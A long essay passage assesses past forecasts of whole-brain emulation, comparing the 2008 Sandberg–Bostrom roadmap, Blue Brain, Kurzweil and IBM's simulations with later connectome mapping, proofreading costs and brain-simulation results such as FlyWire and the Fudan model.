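The thinnest axons and the necks of the small spines on which many synapses sit are about 50 nanometres across. The consensus at the 2007 workshop was that a scan would need voxels of 5×5×50 nanometres to follow them. Sandberg and Bostrom put the total for a human brain at 1.4 × 10^21 voxels in one place and 1.1 × 10^21 in another. The lower figure is consistent with the brain volume of 1.4 litres they use elsewhere.

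Later work supports this estimate. Zanichelli and colleagues assume cubes 10 nanometres on a side, which have nearly the same volume. They estimate that storing the images of a human brain would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is 10^21 bytes). The best AI compression methods shrink such images up to 128-fold, which would reduce the total to about 20 exabytes, or 2 × 10^19 bytes.

Sandberg and Bostrom compared 18 scanning methods by resolution. These are the ones that matter most here:

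| Method | Resolution in 2008 | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| MRI microscopy | 3 micrometres | Far too coarse to show axons |
| Knife-edge scanning microscopy (uses light) | 0.3 × 0.5 micrometres | Too coarse for thin axons; few suitable stains |
| X-ray microscopy | 30 nanometres | Possibly too coarse; radiation damages tissue |
| Block-face electron microscopy | 1–20 nanometres, in layers of 50–70 | Slow; destroys each layer |
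| Focused ion beam electron microscopy | 1–20 nanometres, in layers of 30–50 | Slow; small blocks; destroys each layer |
| ATLUM (collects sections on tape for a scanning microscope) | 5 nanometres, in sections of 40 | Slow imaging |
| Electron tomography of serial sections | 1 nanometre, in sections of 50 | People had to collect sections by hand |
| Array tomography | 1–20 nanometres, or 50 × 200 × 200 for fluorescent stains | Chemical detail much coarser than structural detail |

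They concluded that if an electrophysiological model or something simpler is enough, microscopes were already sharp enough. The remaining problem was to manage the tissue and data and to scale up to large brains. (Their closing discussion is slightly more cautious and calls for "relatively modest increases" in resolution.)

The forecast was right about wiring. Every large map since then has used electron microscopy at about this resolution. But resolution alone is not enough for an electrophysiological model, which also depends on the cells' chemistry, and electron microscopy mostly misses that. Sandberg and Bostrom gave the example of synapses that are "silent" because they lack a type of receptor, but look the same as active ones under an electron microscope.

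Speed was the more obvious problem. As a near-term trial, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed tracing about a hundred neurons through 10 cubic millimetres of a cat's or monkey's visual system. At the required resolution, that volume contains 8 × 10^15 voxels. Block-face microscopes recorded about 100,000 voxels a second, so they would have taken some 2,000 years. Scanning sections on tape was ten times faster but would still have taken about 200 years. Researchers could reduce this to months by imaging the whole tape coarsely, then rescanning in detail only the parts that contained the chosen neurons, perhaps a thousandth of the volume.

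The roadmap described slicing a whole human brain in 3.5 years with 1,000 machines, each ten times as fast as the one that existed. A thousand microscopes with 1,000 electron beams each would then image a tenth of the tissue at full resolution in less than four years. The roadmap estimated that a 1,000-beam microscope could be built within ten years, because the chip industry was developing similar machines to draw circuits.

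### What researchers have mapped

Until the 2020s, the only complete connectome of an adult animal was that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and whose map dates from 1986. The largest maps since then are of flies and of small pieces of mammalian cortex. Most figures in the table come from Zanichelli and colleagues, and the exact neuron count for FlyWire, an international consortium that mapped a female fly's brain, comes from BioTechniques' *What is connectomics?*

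| Map | Volume, mm³ | Neurons | Synapses | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of a female fly's brain, "hemibrain" (2020) | Part of 0.04 | Over 22,000 | 20 million | 50–100 person-years of proofreading |
| Female fly brain, FlyWire (2024) | 0.04 | 139,255 | 50 million | 33 person-years of proofreading |
| Human temporal cortex, H01 (2024) | 1 | 16,000 | 150 million | 326 days of imaging; 104 neurons fully proofread |
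| Mouse visual cortex, MICrONS (2025) | 1 | 120,000 | 523 million | Nine years; small fraction proofread |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord (2025) | 0.054 | 166,000 | Millions | Fully proofread |

The MICrONS programme began in 2016 with about $100 million from IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The money also paid for AI research and for recordings of the mouse's brain activity before the researchers sliced the brain. The cubic millimetre that MICrONS mapped is about 0.2% of a mouse brain. The human sample, which a surgeon removed from a patient with epilepsy, is about 0.00007% of a human brain.

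The male fly map includes the nerve cord, which FlyWire left out. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* describes it as one seamless map of the brain and nerve cord of a single animal. The cord contains about 33,000 neurons and is roughly equivalent to a person's spinal cord. With both parts in one map, researchers can now follow signals from the brain towards the muscles.

A larval zebrafish, with about 100,000 neurons, will probably be the first vertebrate with a complete connectome. Several teams have imaged whole brains of these fish, and in late 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues expected the first finished map within one to two years.

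These results can be used to check a forecast about cortical minicolumns, which are narrow vertical columns of about a hundred neurons each. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it should be possible "in the very near future" to build a detailed connectome of the brain, particularly the exact connections between minicolumns. They named two instruments for doing this, ATLUM and the knife-edge microscope. The knife-edge microscope could not have done it, because its resolution was six times coarser than the thinnest axons.

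This forecast failed for a whole human brain but did better for a piece of cortex. If "very near" means within five years, it was due in 2013. The MICrONS and H01 teams released draft maps containing many minicolumns in 2021, so it came true eight years late. Even that is a generous reading, because the drafts were full of tracing errors and "exact" doesn't describe them well.

The forecasts of scanning speed are harder to score. In 2014 the German company Zeiss introduced a 61-beam microscope, which it rated at up to 1.2 billion pixels a second. That is slightly faster than Sandberg and Bostrom expected from 1,000 beams, so the rated speed came earlier than they forecast, even though no microscope with 1,000 beams had arrived early.

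The microscope was much slower in use. The H01 team imaged with one for 326 days and produced 1.4 × 10^15 bytes of data, an average of about 50 million voxels a second. The roadmap's plan allowed less than four years. At the H01 team's pace, 1,000 microscopes would need about 1,000 years to image a human brain, or a century if they imaged only a tenth of it at full resolution.

Sandberg and Bostrom judged scanning techniques well. The Harvard laboratory that developed ATLUM later produced H01 with a newer machine that also collects sections on tape. Janelia used a focused ion beam for the hemibrain. Sandberg and Bostrom seriously doubted that transmission microscopes could handle very large volumes, because people had to lift each section onto a tiny grid by hand. But they suggested that a machine might collect sections on tape with ready-made slots, and MICrONS later used almost exactly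 that method.

The roadmap's forecast for a 10-cubic-millimetre trial looks worse. The trial seemed feasible in the near term in 2008, but nobody has carried it out. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues described 10 cubic millimetres of mouse brain as the target of current efforts. The current efforts are more ambitious than the trial because they aim for a dense map rather than a hundred selected neurons.

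### From hand tracing to machine learning

In 2001, tracing cell membranes by hand took one to two hours per cubic micrometre. A fly's brain has a volume of about 40 million cubic micrometres, so mapping one this way would have taken 20,000 to 40,000 person-years. A cubic millimetre of cortex would have taken at least half a million.

Most of the tracing programs that Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed detected edges or followed tube-shaped objects through the images. These programs had trouble where cells touched or where dendrites had spines, because they were designed for smooth, separate cylinders. Sandberg and Bostrom also mentioned a more robust method that learned from real examples. Modern programs take this approach, using neural networks that learn from tissue people have already traced to predict which neighbouring voxels belong to the same cell.

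Fly mapping became much faster as a result. When a team imaged a whole female fly brain in 2018, tracing took an average of 11.2 hours per neuron for 120 neurons. The hemibrain project used automatic segmentation and needed five to nine hours per neuron. FlyWire's 33 person-years work out at just under half an hour per neuron. This is 600 to 1,200 times faster than the 2001 rate, although the comparison slightly overstates the improvement because proofreaders leave many small fragments unattached.

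FlyWire used the images from 2018, and its map took another six years to finish, so imaging was not the slow part in this case.

Mammalian neurons are harder to proofread than fly neurons. The MICrONS volume has about 4,400 synapses per neuron, compared with about 360 in FlyWire, and mammalian axons branch over much longer distances. This is why most neurons in both cubic-millimetre maps are still automated reconstructions that have not been fully proofread, so their neuron counts are not directly comparable with the fly's.

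In *ConnectomeBench2* (2026), Brown, Farkas and colleagues still describe proofreading as the step that limits the speed of connectomics. They released 716,485 decisions by expert proofreaders, with more than 4.5 million images from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly tissue, and trained a single neural network on both split and merge errors. Using proofreading decisions as training data could matter a lot, because earlier projects treated them mainly as a burden.

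*Probe-EM* (2026) presents a tracing method that reduces manual proofreading time by 33.4%. That is useful to a laboratory, but making proofreading 100 times cheaper would take about a dozen successive improvements of that size.

### What a mouse brain would cost

The Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it $7–21 billion. Proofreading would therefore make up 97% or more of the total, so cheaper imaging would barely reduce it.

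A mouse has about 70 million neurons, so the proofreading estimate comes to $100–300 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues reach a similar figure from past projects. Adjusted for inflation, the original worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron, from preparing the tissue to checking the result, and recent zebrafish projects cost about $100. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. That may be too low, because mouse neurons are larger and more tangled than those of a fish larva.

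Zanichelli and colleagues report that the latest AI systems make at least ten times fewer errors of some important kinds, reducing the cost of proofreading a cubic millimetre of mammalian brain to about the cost of imaging it. If the same were true of a whole mouse brain, Wellcome's total would fall from at least $7 billion to $400–600 million.

It may not be true of a whole brain, which is more than 400 times larger. A long axon crosses many more sections there and can be lost at each one. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues still call proofreading the cost bottleneck in the shorter web version of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025). Thomas Macrina, who worked on the MICrONS map, told Princeton Engineering that the project had made the methods much faster. He is in a good position to know, but he also co-founded a company that sells tracing and proofreading.

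Another approach is to make the cells easier to tell apart. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit developer of brain-mapping tools, is working on a method called PRISM, in which neurons produce different combinations of marker proteins. Software can use these combinations as barcodes to match two distant fragments of the same cell, even if it has failed to trace the cell between them.

In PRISM, researchers read the barcodes by expansion microscopy. They soak the tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging the cells until details otherwise too small are visible under a light microscope. E11 Bio expects the cost of whole-brain connectomics to fall at least 100-fold. By Wellcome's figures, mapping a mouse brain would then cost about $70–210 million. Most of that range is below the estimate for electron microscopy alone, so PRISM would have to make imaging cheaper as well. So far, researchers have shown that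 they can use barcodes to match fragments across gaps, but they have not mapped a whole brain this way.

*Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics (2024)* rates electron microscopy as the most reliable near-term way to image a whole mouse brain, because expansion microscopy did not yet have a high-throughput pipeline. It argues that one is likely fairly soon.

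The roadmap doesn't list expansion microscopy, which enlarges the tissue before imaging it, because nobody had invented it yet. Sandberg and Bostrom discussed several ways to get around the limit that the wavelength of light sets on a microscope's resolution, but none of them enlarged the tissue. Expansion microscopy has since reached a resolution of about 20 nanometres, which is sharp enough to trace mouse cortex densely, so the workshop's requirement of 5 nanometres was probably stricter than necessary. The method also preserves proteins that electron microscopy can't show.

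### Data turned out to be the limit

In different parts of their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom gave different answers about what would hold brain emulation back. They thought the bottleneck in 2008 was processing and interpreting images more than obtaining them, and they expected better computers to remove it in the long run. They called working out the properties of cells and synapses from images the "hardest and currently least understood issue". But in their closing discussion, they named computing power and the money for large scanning and processing facilities as the factors most likely to hold back large simulations.

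That last forecast assumed that the research otherwise succeeded, so strictly speaking it isn't due yet, but it was a poor guide to the following 18 years. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10^14 FLOPS, which a single modern GPU can deliver. The model also needs one to two terabytes of memory. The GPU with the most memory had 288 gigabytes, so the model would have to be spread over four to seven of them. Memory and the links between chips, rather than raw speed, are now the main hardware problems for models of mammalian brains.

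The more basic problem is that researchers don't have the data to set the models' parameters. Many combinations of synapse strengths and cell properties could fit the same connectome. To choose among them, researchers would like recordings of activity from the same animal whose brain they later map, but very few such datasets exist.

Recording is also much further from completion than mapping. The best recordings of larval zebrafish cover about 80% of the brain, but they usually sample it only about once a second, which is far too slow to detect individual signals. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons at once, or roughly 1% of the brain. Researchers can take years to image dead tissue, but they have to record a living brain while it works, and light and electrodes can reach only part of it. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore expect the gap between mapping and recording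 to last.

The roundworm shows how little a wiring map alone may reveal. Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that researchers had the worm's full wiring but lacked detailed measurements of how its small neurons behave electrically. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues described nearly the same gap. They also report that up to 40–50% of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex. Filling gaps in one worm's data with measurements from others might make it possible to emulate a typical worm, but it would be an unreliable way to copy a particular one.

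Lack of money did hold the field back, but in 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom had the cost of facilities in mind, and most of Wellcome's estimate was for people's time. The New York Times (2025) reported that Congress had cut the budget of the BRAIN Initiative, the US programme that supports work towards a whole mouse brain map, by 40%, and that President Trump had then signed a further cut of 20%. The two cuts together would leave about half the original budget. If AI takes over most proofreading, imaging will become the largest cost, and the forecast about facilities could still come true.

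Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. The pace of such a small field depends unusually heavily on a few grants and laboratories, which no list of technical components can predict.

Dividing the job into parts worked well for questions that could be answered from physics and existing machines. Sandberg and Bostrom correctly judged which microscopes could resolve a synapse, how much data scanning a brain would produce, and that flies were a promising early target. Complete maps have also come in the expected order, from worm to fly. A fish is next, and no mammal's brain has been completely mapped yet.

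Forecasting from a roadmap predicted the pace of progress poorly, because a working demonstration on a small piece of tissue gives almost no information about how soon someone will do the same thing a million times more cheaply. Progress was slower than the roadmap suggested, even with unexpected help from machine learning and expansion microscopy. Without that help, the forecasts would look considerably worse.

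A cost trend would have helped with these forecasts. The cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 in 1986 to $100 in 2025, which implies a tenfold drop about every 18 years, several times slower than for computing. At $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. If the trend continued, the cost would be about $330 billion in 2050, the date one expert survey gave for a full human map. A trend based on two points is very rough, and recent AI methods may well lower costs faster. But to map a human brain for $1 billion by 2050, they would have to beat the trend by a factor of more than 300.

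## Forecasts from confidence in neuroscience: simulating brains

If mapping costs keep falling at their past rate, a complete wiring map of a human brain will still cost hundreds of billions of dollars in 2050. Yet some of the best-known forecasts of the 2000s were for a working model of the human brain by 2019 or 2029. The forecasters thought neuroscientists knew, or would soon know, enough about neurons in general to build a brain without tracing every connection in a real one.

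### Markram's ten years

The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, Switzerland, using an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. He wanted to build biologically accurate software models of brains, starting with a rodent's and ending with a human's. At first he was cautious about the timeline, saying in 2006 that the project would probably "outlive all of us", according to Boston University's *Mind over matter*.

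Three years later, in a July 2009 TED talk titled *Supercomputing the brain's secrets*, Markram said that building a brain was not impossible and that "We can do it within 10 years." He said that if the project succeeded, it would send a hologram to speak at TED. News reports said he had promised a human brain, which was fair, since he had opened the talk by saying that this was the goal.

By then his laboratory had spent 15 years cataloguing the cells of the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain. His team had used this catalogue to model one neocortical column from a rat, with about 10,000 neurons and 10 million synapses. Markram argued that every brain has different cells in different places, but that the pattern of the circuitry is the same throughout a species. A model could therefore follow the pattern without copying anyone's wiring. He also said a handful of known equations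 describe how neurons fire and signal to each other. The team still needed a big enough computer, and he estimated that each neuron required about as much computing as one laptop provides.

A human brain has 8.6 million times as many neurons as the column. A blog post from the same month, *Artificial Brain in 10 Years?* (2009), estimated that even if computing power doubled every 18 months, supercomputers would need about 36 years to reach that scale. That was reason enough to reject Markram's date. But the post also named hardware as the biggest obstacle, and a lack of data later proved to be a bigger one.

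Markram's forecast was due in 2019, and it failed. Nobody has yet simulated a whole human brain at the level of detail he used for the column, let alone shown that such a model works like a brain.

### Kurzweil's 2029

Kurzweil allowed more time. Soon after his 2005 book came out, he said in an interview carried by Computerwoche that by the late 2020s people would be able to simulate every brain region accurately and in detail, and called this a conservative expectation. He later told WNYC Studios that people would finish reverse-engineering the human brain by 2029. When O'Keefe (2013) asked in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* how long it would take to build a functioning artificial brain, Kurzweil answered that he had consistently said 2029.

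He based the date on exponential growth in knowledge. According to AI Impacts' reconstruction of the argument in his 2005 book, the resolution of brain-scanning tools and the amount of brain data both double every year, and working models follow soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never measured progress in understanding in terms of years, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

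In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a stronger objection, quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011). They described a "complexity brake", in which the more closely researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so each advance also reveals more work to do. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen concluded that a detailed scientific understanding of the brain was unlikely even by 2045.

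Recordings of living neurons give a rough check on Kurzweil's growth rate. Maximilian Schons, who led the work on the 2025 brain emulation report, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that electrodes in the 1980s could sample perhaps five cells 200 times a second, and that microscopes can now record a million cells about 20 times a second. He calls this a 1,000-fold improvement in 40 years, although his figures multiply out to 20,000-fold. Even a 20,000-fold improvement means doubling only every 2.8 years. Doubling every year for 40 years would have produced a trillionfold improvement.

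Kurzweil also pointed to existing detailed mathematical models of human brain regions. In Edge's *The Singularity* he said they covered "several dozen regions", but he told WNYC there were 20. Many such models use conventional programming to reproduce what a region does, such as locating a sound. These models can be useful engineering, but they don't show that anyone could join them into a brain.

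His forecast comes due in about three years. It will very probably fail, because researchers don't have an accurate model of all the regions of a mouse's brain.

### What a brain simulation computes

The simplest widely used model of a spiking neuron keeps track of a single number, the voltage V across the cell's membrane:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R × I(t)

Here I(t) is the current arriving through the neuron's synapses, R is the cell's electrical resistance, and τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks back to its resting value, V_rest. When V reaches a threshold, the program records a spike and resets V. After a short delay, it adds the synapse's strength, w, to the input of each neuron that receives the signal. The program repeats these steps for every neuron, advancing the simulation by a fraction of a millisecond each time.

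Blue Brain's neurons were much more detailed. Its programmers divided each cell into hundreds of compartments, each with its own voltage, and calculated the currents through different kinds of ion channel in each one.

The behavior of the whole network depends mostly on which neurons connect to which and on all the values of w, so neither set of equations determines it. A language model has the same number of parameters before and after training, but before training it produces gibberish. Similarly, a simulation with the right number of neurons but the wrong connections won't behave like the brain it is meant to simulate.

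Dharmendra Modha's group at IBM's Almaden laboratory ran four increasingly large models of the cortex between 2006 and 2009. According to Modha (2009), the first had 52 billion synapses and used a machine with 1 terabyte of memory, and the last had 8.61 trillion synapses and used one with 144 terabytes. All four machines had between 16 and 19 bytes of memory per synapse. The models grew because IBM had access to more memory, and their neuron and synapse counts are almost no guide to how well anyone understood the cortex.

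### The cat-scale simulation

IBM announced the largest of the four on 18 November 2009. It had 1.62 billion neurons, more than a cat's cortex has, and modelled each one as a single compartment. The synapses could change strength as the simulation ran. Much of the wiring followed statistics from a detailed study of cat cortex, so at best it resembled a typical cat's. When the researchers stimulated the model, activity spread through it in patterns much like those experimenters had measured in real brains. The model sometimes alternated between active and quiet periods, as brains do in sleep.

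Modha and his co-authors also predicted that in 2019, on a supercomputer with a speed of 1 exaflop and 4 petabytes of memory, "a near real-time human-scale simulation may become possible". The requirements follow from scaling up their model, which was about 4.5% of the size of the human cortex and ran at 1/83 of real time on a 0.5-petaflop machine. Multiplying 0.5 by 83 and dividing by 0.045 gives about 920 petaflops, or nearly an exaflop. They got the date by extending the trend in supercomputer speeds by ten years.

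Within days, Markram wrote an angry letter to IBM's chief technology officer and copied it to reporters. eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam* reports that he called the work a "hoax" and a "PR stunt". He said the simulation did not reach even the level of an ant's brain, according to Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation as "Shameful and Unethical"* (2009). On scientific grounds, he objected that IBM's simulated neurons were far too simple.

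IBM had a reasonable reply, and had published much of it before he complained. Modha said in his announcement that the rat-scale simulation does not sniff cheese, that the cat-scale one does not chase the rat, and that neuroscientists did not yet know how to wire up a cognitive system. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) adds that Modha corrected every journalist who called it a cat brain. The work had won the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards advances in high-performance computing. Ben Chandler, a doctoral student working on a rival project, was impressed that IBM had spread the computation over 147,000 processors with only a 0.3% difference in load between them.

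The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung thought Markram had raised doubts about his own project, Blue Brain, too. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt in Scientific American, Seung praises the realism of Blue Brain's neurons but calls the lack of a clear test of success a potentially fatal flaw, since anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and claim that the result is like a brain.

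He also criticised how Markram's team had wired the column. Nobody had a connectome of the cortex, so the team relied on Peters' rule, which says that a synapse forms with some fixed probability wherever an axon touches a dendrite. Researchers had already found exceptions, and Seung expected many more. If the rule is wrong, the simulation will be wired incorrectly however accurate its model neurons are.

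I think Seung was the most convincing of the three. IBM's claim about scale was accurate, and Markram was right that scale proves little. But Markram proposed judging a simulation by the detail of its parts, which also doesn't show whether the whole simulation works.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Despite the quarrel, Markram's plan attracted far more money. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which took over related goals and planned to spend about €1 billion over ten years. Markram led it, and its most publicised aim was to simulate the human brain.

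In July 2014 more than 150 neuroscientists sent the European Commission an open letter criticizing the project, and several hundred others soon added their names. The immediate cause was a plan to drop much of the project's research on cognition from its next phase. The signatories thought the project was too narrow and badly run, and threatened to boycott it unless the Commission reviewed it independently. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in March 2015. The project then replaced the three-man executive committee that included Markram, and shifted its main effort from simulating a brain to building shared research tools.

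The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million, around two-thirds of it from the EU. Blue Brain continued separately at EPFL until the end of 2024. In 2015 its team published a model of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a rat's cortex. A later model had 4.2 million neurons, about 2% of the number in a rat's brain.

Defenders of the two projects point to results that other scientists can use. The Human Brain Project produced a detailed atlas of the human brain and EBRAINS, an online platform with brain data and simulation software. Its engineers developed computers with brain-inspired chips, and its researchers built models of individual epilepsy patients' brains to help surgeons decide where to operate. Schons gives a mild version of this defence in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, arguing that the work advanced useful tools and data, although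 several of the original goals proved harder than expected.

I find the defence convincing as an argument that the money wasn't wasted, but it doesn't make the forecast right. Europe paid for one of the largest projects in the history of neuroscience partly to simulate a human brain, and within about two years the project's leaders had dropped that as the main goal. Bad management probably caused some of the delay, but the larger obstacle was that nobody knew how to connect the model neurons, as Seung had described.

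### Worms

In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that nothing seemed to prevent an attempt to emulate an invertebrate. This was literally correct, since volunteers and scientists started the OpenWorm project in the early 2010s. They produced a model of the roundworm *C. elegans* that combined the worm's neural wiring with its ion channels and body mechanics. A newer Chinese model, BAAIWorm, adds a full loop in which the simulated worm senses its surroundings, moves, and senses the result.

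If the statement implied that an attempt would soon succeed, it was wrong. Schons says the behaviour of both models is still limited in range and often inaccurate. This is disappointing for such a small, fully mapped nervous system, and critics of brain emulation often bring it up.

The worm is harder to simulate than it looks, though. Seung explains that its roughly 300 neurons fall into about 100 types, so nearly every neuron may need its own model, shared only with its twin on the other side of the body. In a human brain, one model of a cell type might serve for millions of cells. Most of the worm's neurons also don't fire spikes, which rules out the standard simple equations, and the original connectome didn't show which synapses excite the next cell and which inhibit it.

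Recording from a worm is also hard. The best recordings cover about half its neurons when researchers hold it still, and less than a third when it crawls. According to Schons, its head swings nearly twice its width each second, and its body twists into shapes that no current algorithm can track.

This weakens the critics' argument, but it also counts against the roadmap's forecast that emulations of simple animals would come first and lead to harder ones. An animal with few neurons takes little computing power to simulate, but it may not be much easier to measure.

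### The fly that tastes sugar

In 2009 IEEE Spectrum said that nobody could simulate even a fruit fly's reaction to a drink of sugar water. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, simulated roughly that reaction.

They used the wiring of a real fly from the FlyWire map and gave more than 127,000 neurons the same simple equation, much like the one above. They set the strength of each connection to its number of synapses, positive if the sending cell's neurotransmitter excites other cells and negative if it inhibits them. They had to tune only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

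The researchers then switched on the neurons that detect sugar and let the activity spread. The model predicted which other neurons would respond and which of them the fly needs to extend its proboscis and feed. It also predicted that the pathways for sugar and water partly overlap, and that bitter tastes suppress feeding. When the researchers stimulated neurons that sense touch on the antennae, the model identified the circuit that makes a fly groom them. They checked many of these predictions against living flies, and about nine in ten were correct.

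This is the best evidence so far for the roadmap's central hypothesis that local rules and a wiring map can reproduce behaviour without a theory of the whole brain. The model is still far from an emulated fly. Its neurons were silent until the researchers stimulated them, whereas a real fly's brain is always active, and it could not learn, fly or court a mate. Feeding and grooming are also favourable tests, because they are largely innate reflexes with fairly direct pathways. Behaviour that depends on the animal's experience or mood would probably be much harder to predict from synapse counts.

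Connecting a simulated brain to a simulated body has proved difficult. NeuroMechFly, a detailed physical model of a fly, can walk, groom and steer by sight. But in 2025 its movements came from engineered controllers partly inspired by biology, and its developers had not yet connected it to a simulated brain. Most of the game-playing flies that Mineault examined lacked a full sensory loop, so it is hard to tell whether the fly's wiring or the engineers' controller produced the behaviour.

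### Mouse and human scale

The largest simulations have many more neurons than the fly model and much less real wiring.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses per neuron | Neuron model | Source of wiring | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, cat-scale (2009) | 1.6 billion | 5,300 | One compartment | Statistics from cat cortex | 83 to 1,000 times slower than life |
| IBM, near human-scale (2012) | 65 billion | 250 | Simple, designed for chips | Map of long-distance pathways in the macaque | 388 times slower |
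| Fudan University, human brain (2024) | 86 billion | 600 | Simple | MRI scan and informed guesses | 120 times slower |
| Shiu and colleagues, fly brain (2024) | 127,000 | A few hundred | One compartment | Connectome of a real fly | A laptop can run it |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku (2025) | 9 million | 2,900 | Many compartments | Statistics from mouse data | About 32 times slower |

IBM's second simulation (Modha, 2012) had 40 times as many neurons as the cat-scale model but less than twice as many synapses. Anyone who counted only neurons would have concluded that IBM had nearly reached the scale of the human brain seven years early.

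Schons describes the Fudan simulation as the closest thing yet to a true model of the human brain. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran it on about 14,000 GPUs and simulated about five minutes of brain activity. At the speed the simulation ran, that would have taken ten hours. They inferred the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which is far too coarse to show individual cells. To make the model fit, they also gave each neuron only a tenth to a fifth of the real number of synapses. The GPUs spent much of the time waiting for signals from one another.

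The mouse simulation is smaller and more realistic. Researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions ran it on the supercomputer Fugaku in 2025. The model covered the whole cortex and, as in Blue Brain, each neuron had many compartments. It had no mechanism for learning and no realistic sensory input. The best-tested mouse model is much smaller, with about 230,000 neurons of the visual cortex, roughly 52,000 of them modeled in detail. Its developers adjusted the connections until the activity matched recordings from living mice.

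The roadmap listed several levels of success. The lower levels were an inventory of a brain's parts, a complete scan, and a database that combined them. The next was a functional emulation, which would show a good range of a real brain's basic activity, such as sleeping and waking. The last were the species-generic and individual emulations.

The fly brain meets the criterion for a scan and has much of the database, and Shiu's model is part of the way to a functional emulation. The mouse cortex and Fudan models meet none of the criteria for a whole brain, because no one has completely scanned a mouse or human brain. They do show some brain-like activity, but that is an easy standard to meet, since IBM's model also showed it with invented wiring.

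IBM's forecast for 2019 failed if its words are read in their ordinary sense. The first public machine with the required speed arrived in 2022, and the human-scale simulation came in 2024, running 120 times slower than real time. However, IBM had publicly described its own 2009 run as near real-time, although it was at least 83 times slower than real time. By that standard, the 2024 simulation nearly met the forecast, five years late.

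The hardware estimate itself was quite good for memory. Schons thinks that simulating a human brain with the simplest neurons would take 1 to 3 petabytes, close to IBM's 4, and about 10 exaflops, ten times IBM's figure. (His speed estimate is rough. For a mouse, he gives a figure 50 to 100 times higher than the one in the 2025 report that he co-wrote.)

### Why parts were easier to forecast than function

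A forecaster who knows the price of memory can predict how many synapses a computer will hold, but to predict when a simulation will behave like a brain, the forecaster also has to know when researchers will have made the measurements it depends on.

Those measurements include the strength of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. A fairly simple model neuron has 100 to 10,000 parameters, so at the upper end a human brain would need almost 10^15 parameters, several hundred times as many as the largest AI models of late 2025. AI engineers can train models on existing text, but brain modellers have to collect their data from tissue, a little at a time.

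Wiring and connection strengths aren't enough either. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, change how whole groups of neurons respond, so the same circuit can behave differently in a hungry animal and a well-fed one. A wiring diagram doesn't show how some signalling molecules, as Seung notes, drift out of one synapse and affect distant cells, even ones not connected to the sender.

Schons argues that any real emulation must include the brain's wiring, non-neuronal cells and hormones, accurate activity, and the way connections change with experience. No existing model has all of these. IBM's model let synapses change strength, but this was of little use because the connections themselves were invented.

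Finally, modellers need recordings of the whole brain to test against, because otherwise a model could be wrong about most of it without anyone noticing. Ideally, these would capture every neuron's activity at least 40 times a second for an hour. Researchers come closest in larval zebrafish. In the adult fly they can record only about 1% of the neurons, according to Schons's guide, and in humans practically none.

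This may change first for zebrafish. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded more than 70,000 neurons in one larva while it performed tasks, then imaged the same animal's brain to map its wiring. In 2025 they released the recordings as ZAPBench, a public test of how well models predict the fish's future brain activity from its past activity. Seung had found that Blue Brain lacked this kind of test, which compares models by the accuracy of their predictions, regardless of how many neurons they contain.

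### Current estimates

People who work on brain emulation now expect it to take longer than Markram did. The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expect full emulations of a fruit fly and a larval zebrafish in three to eight years, and of a human probably in a few decades.

Schons estimates that if researchers first succeed in emulating a small animal, a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic and says the costs could be ten times higher, the mouse could take ten years longer, and the human 20 to 50 years longer. He also expects the first emulations to be generic, since researchers will have to combine data from many individuals, and expects copying a particular person to take longer still.

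His date for a human happens to agree with the roadmap's "before mid-century", but with those margins it could easily be 2070 or 2100. The mouse date looks doubtful to me. Schons's own guide says that recording a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever. Recording 70 million neurons 200 times a second would require about 700 times today's data rate, which would take until the early 2050s at the past pace of improvement. A mouse emulation in the 2030s therefore depends on software that can predict how neurons behave from their structure and molecules alone. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored.

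AI could help with that step, as it already does with tracing neurons. Schons doubts it will shorten the whole process as much, because chemical fixation, staining and imaging take time however good the software is. These estimates come mostly from people inside a small field. Zanichelli and colleagues think fewer than 5,000 people work on brain emulation, even counting the neighbouring parts of neuroscience, hardware and software. Insiders know the obstacles best, but they are also the most likely to believe the obstacles can be overcome, as Markram did in 2009.

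## Brain interfaces: forecasts from clinical trials and forecasts from visions

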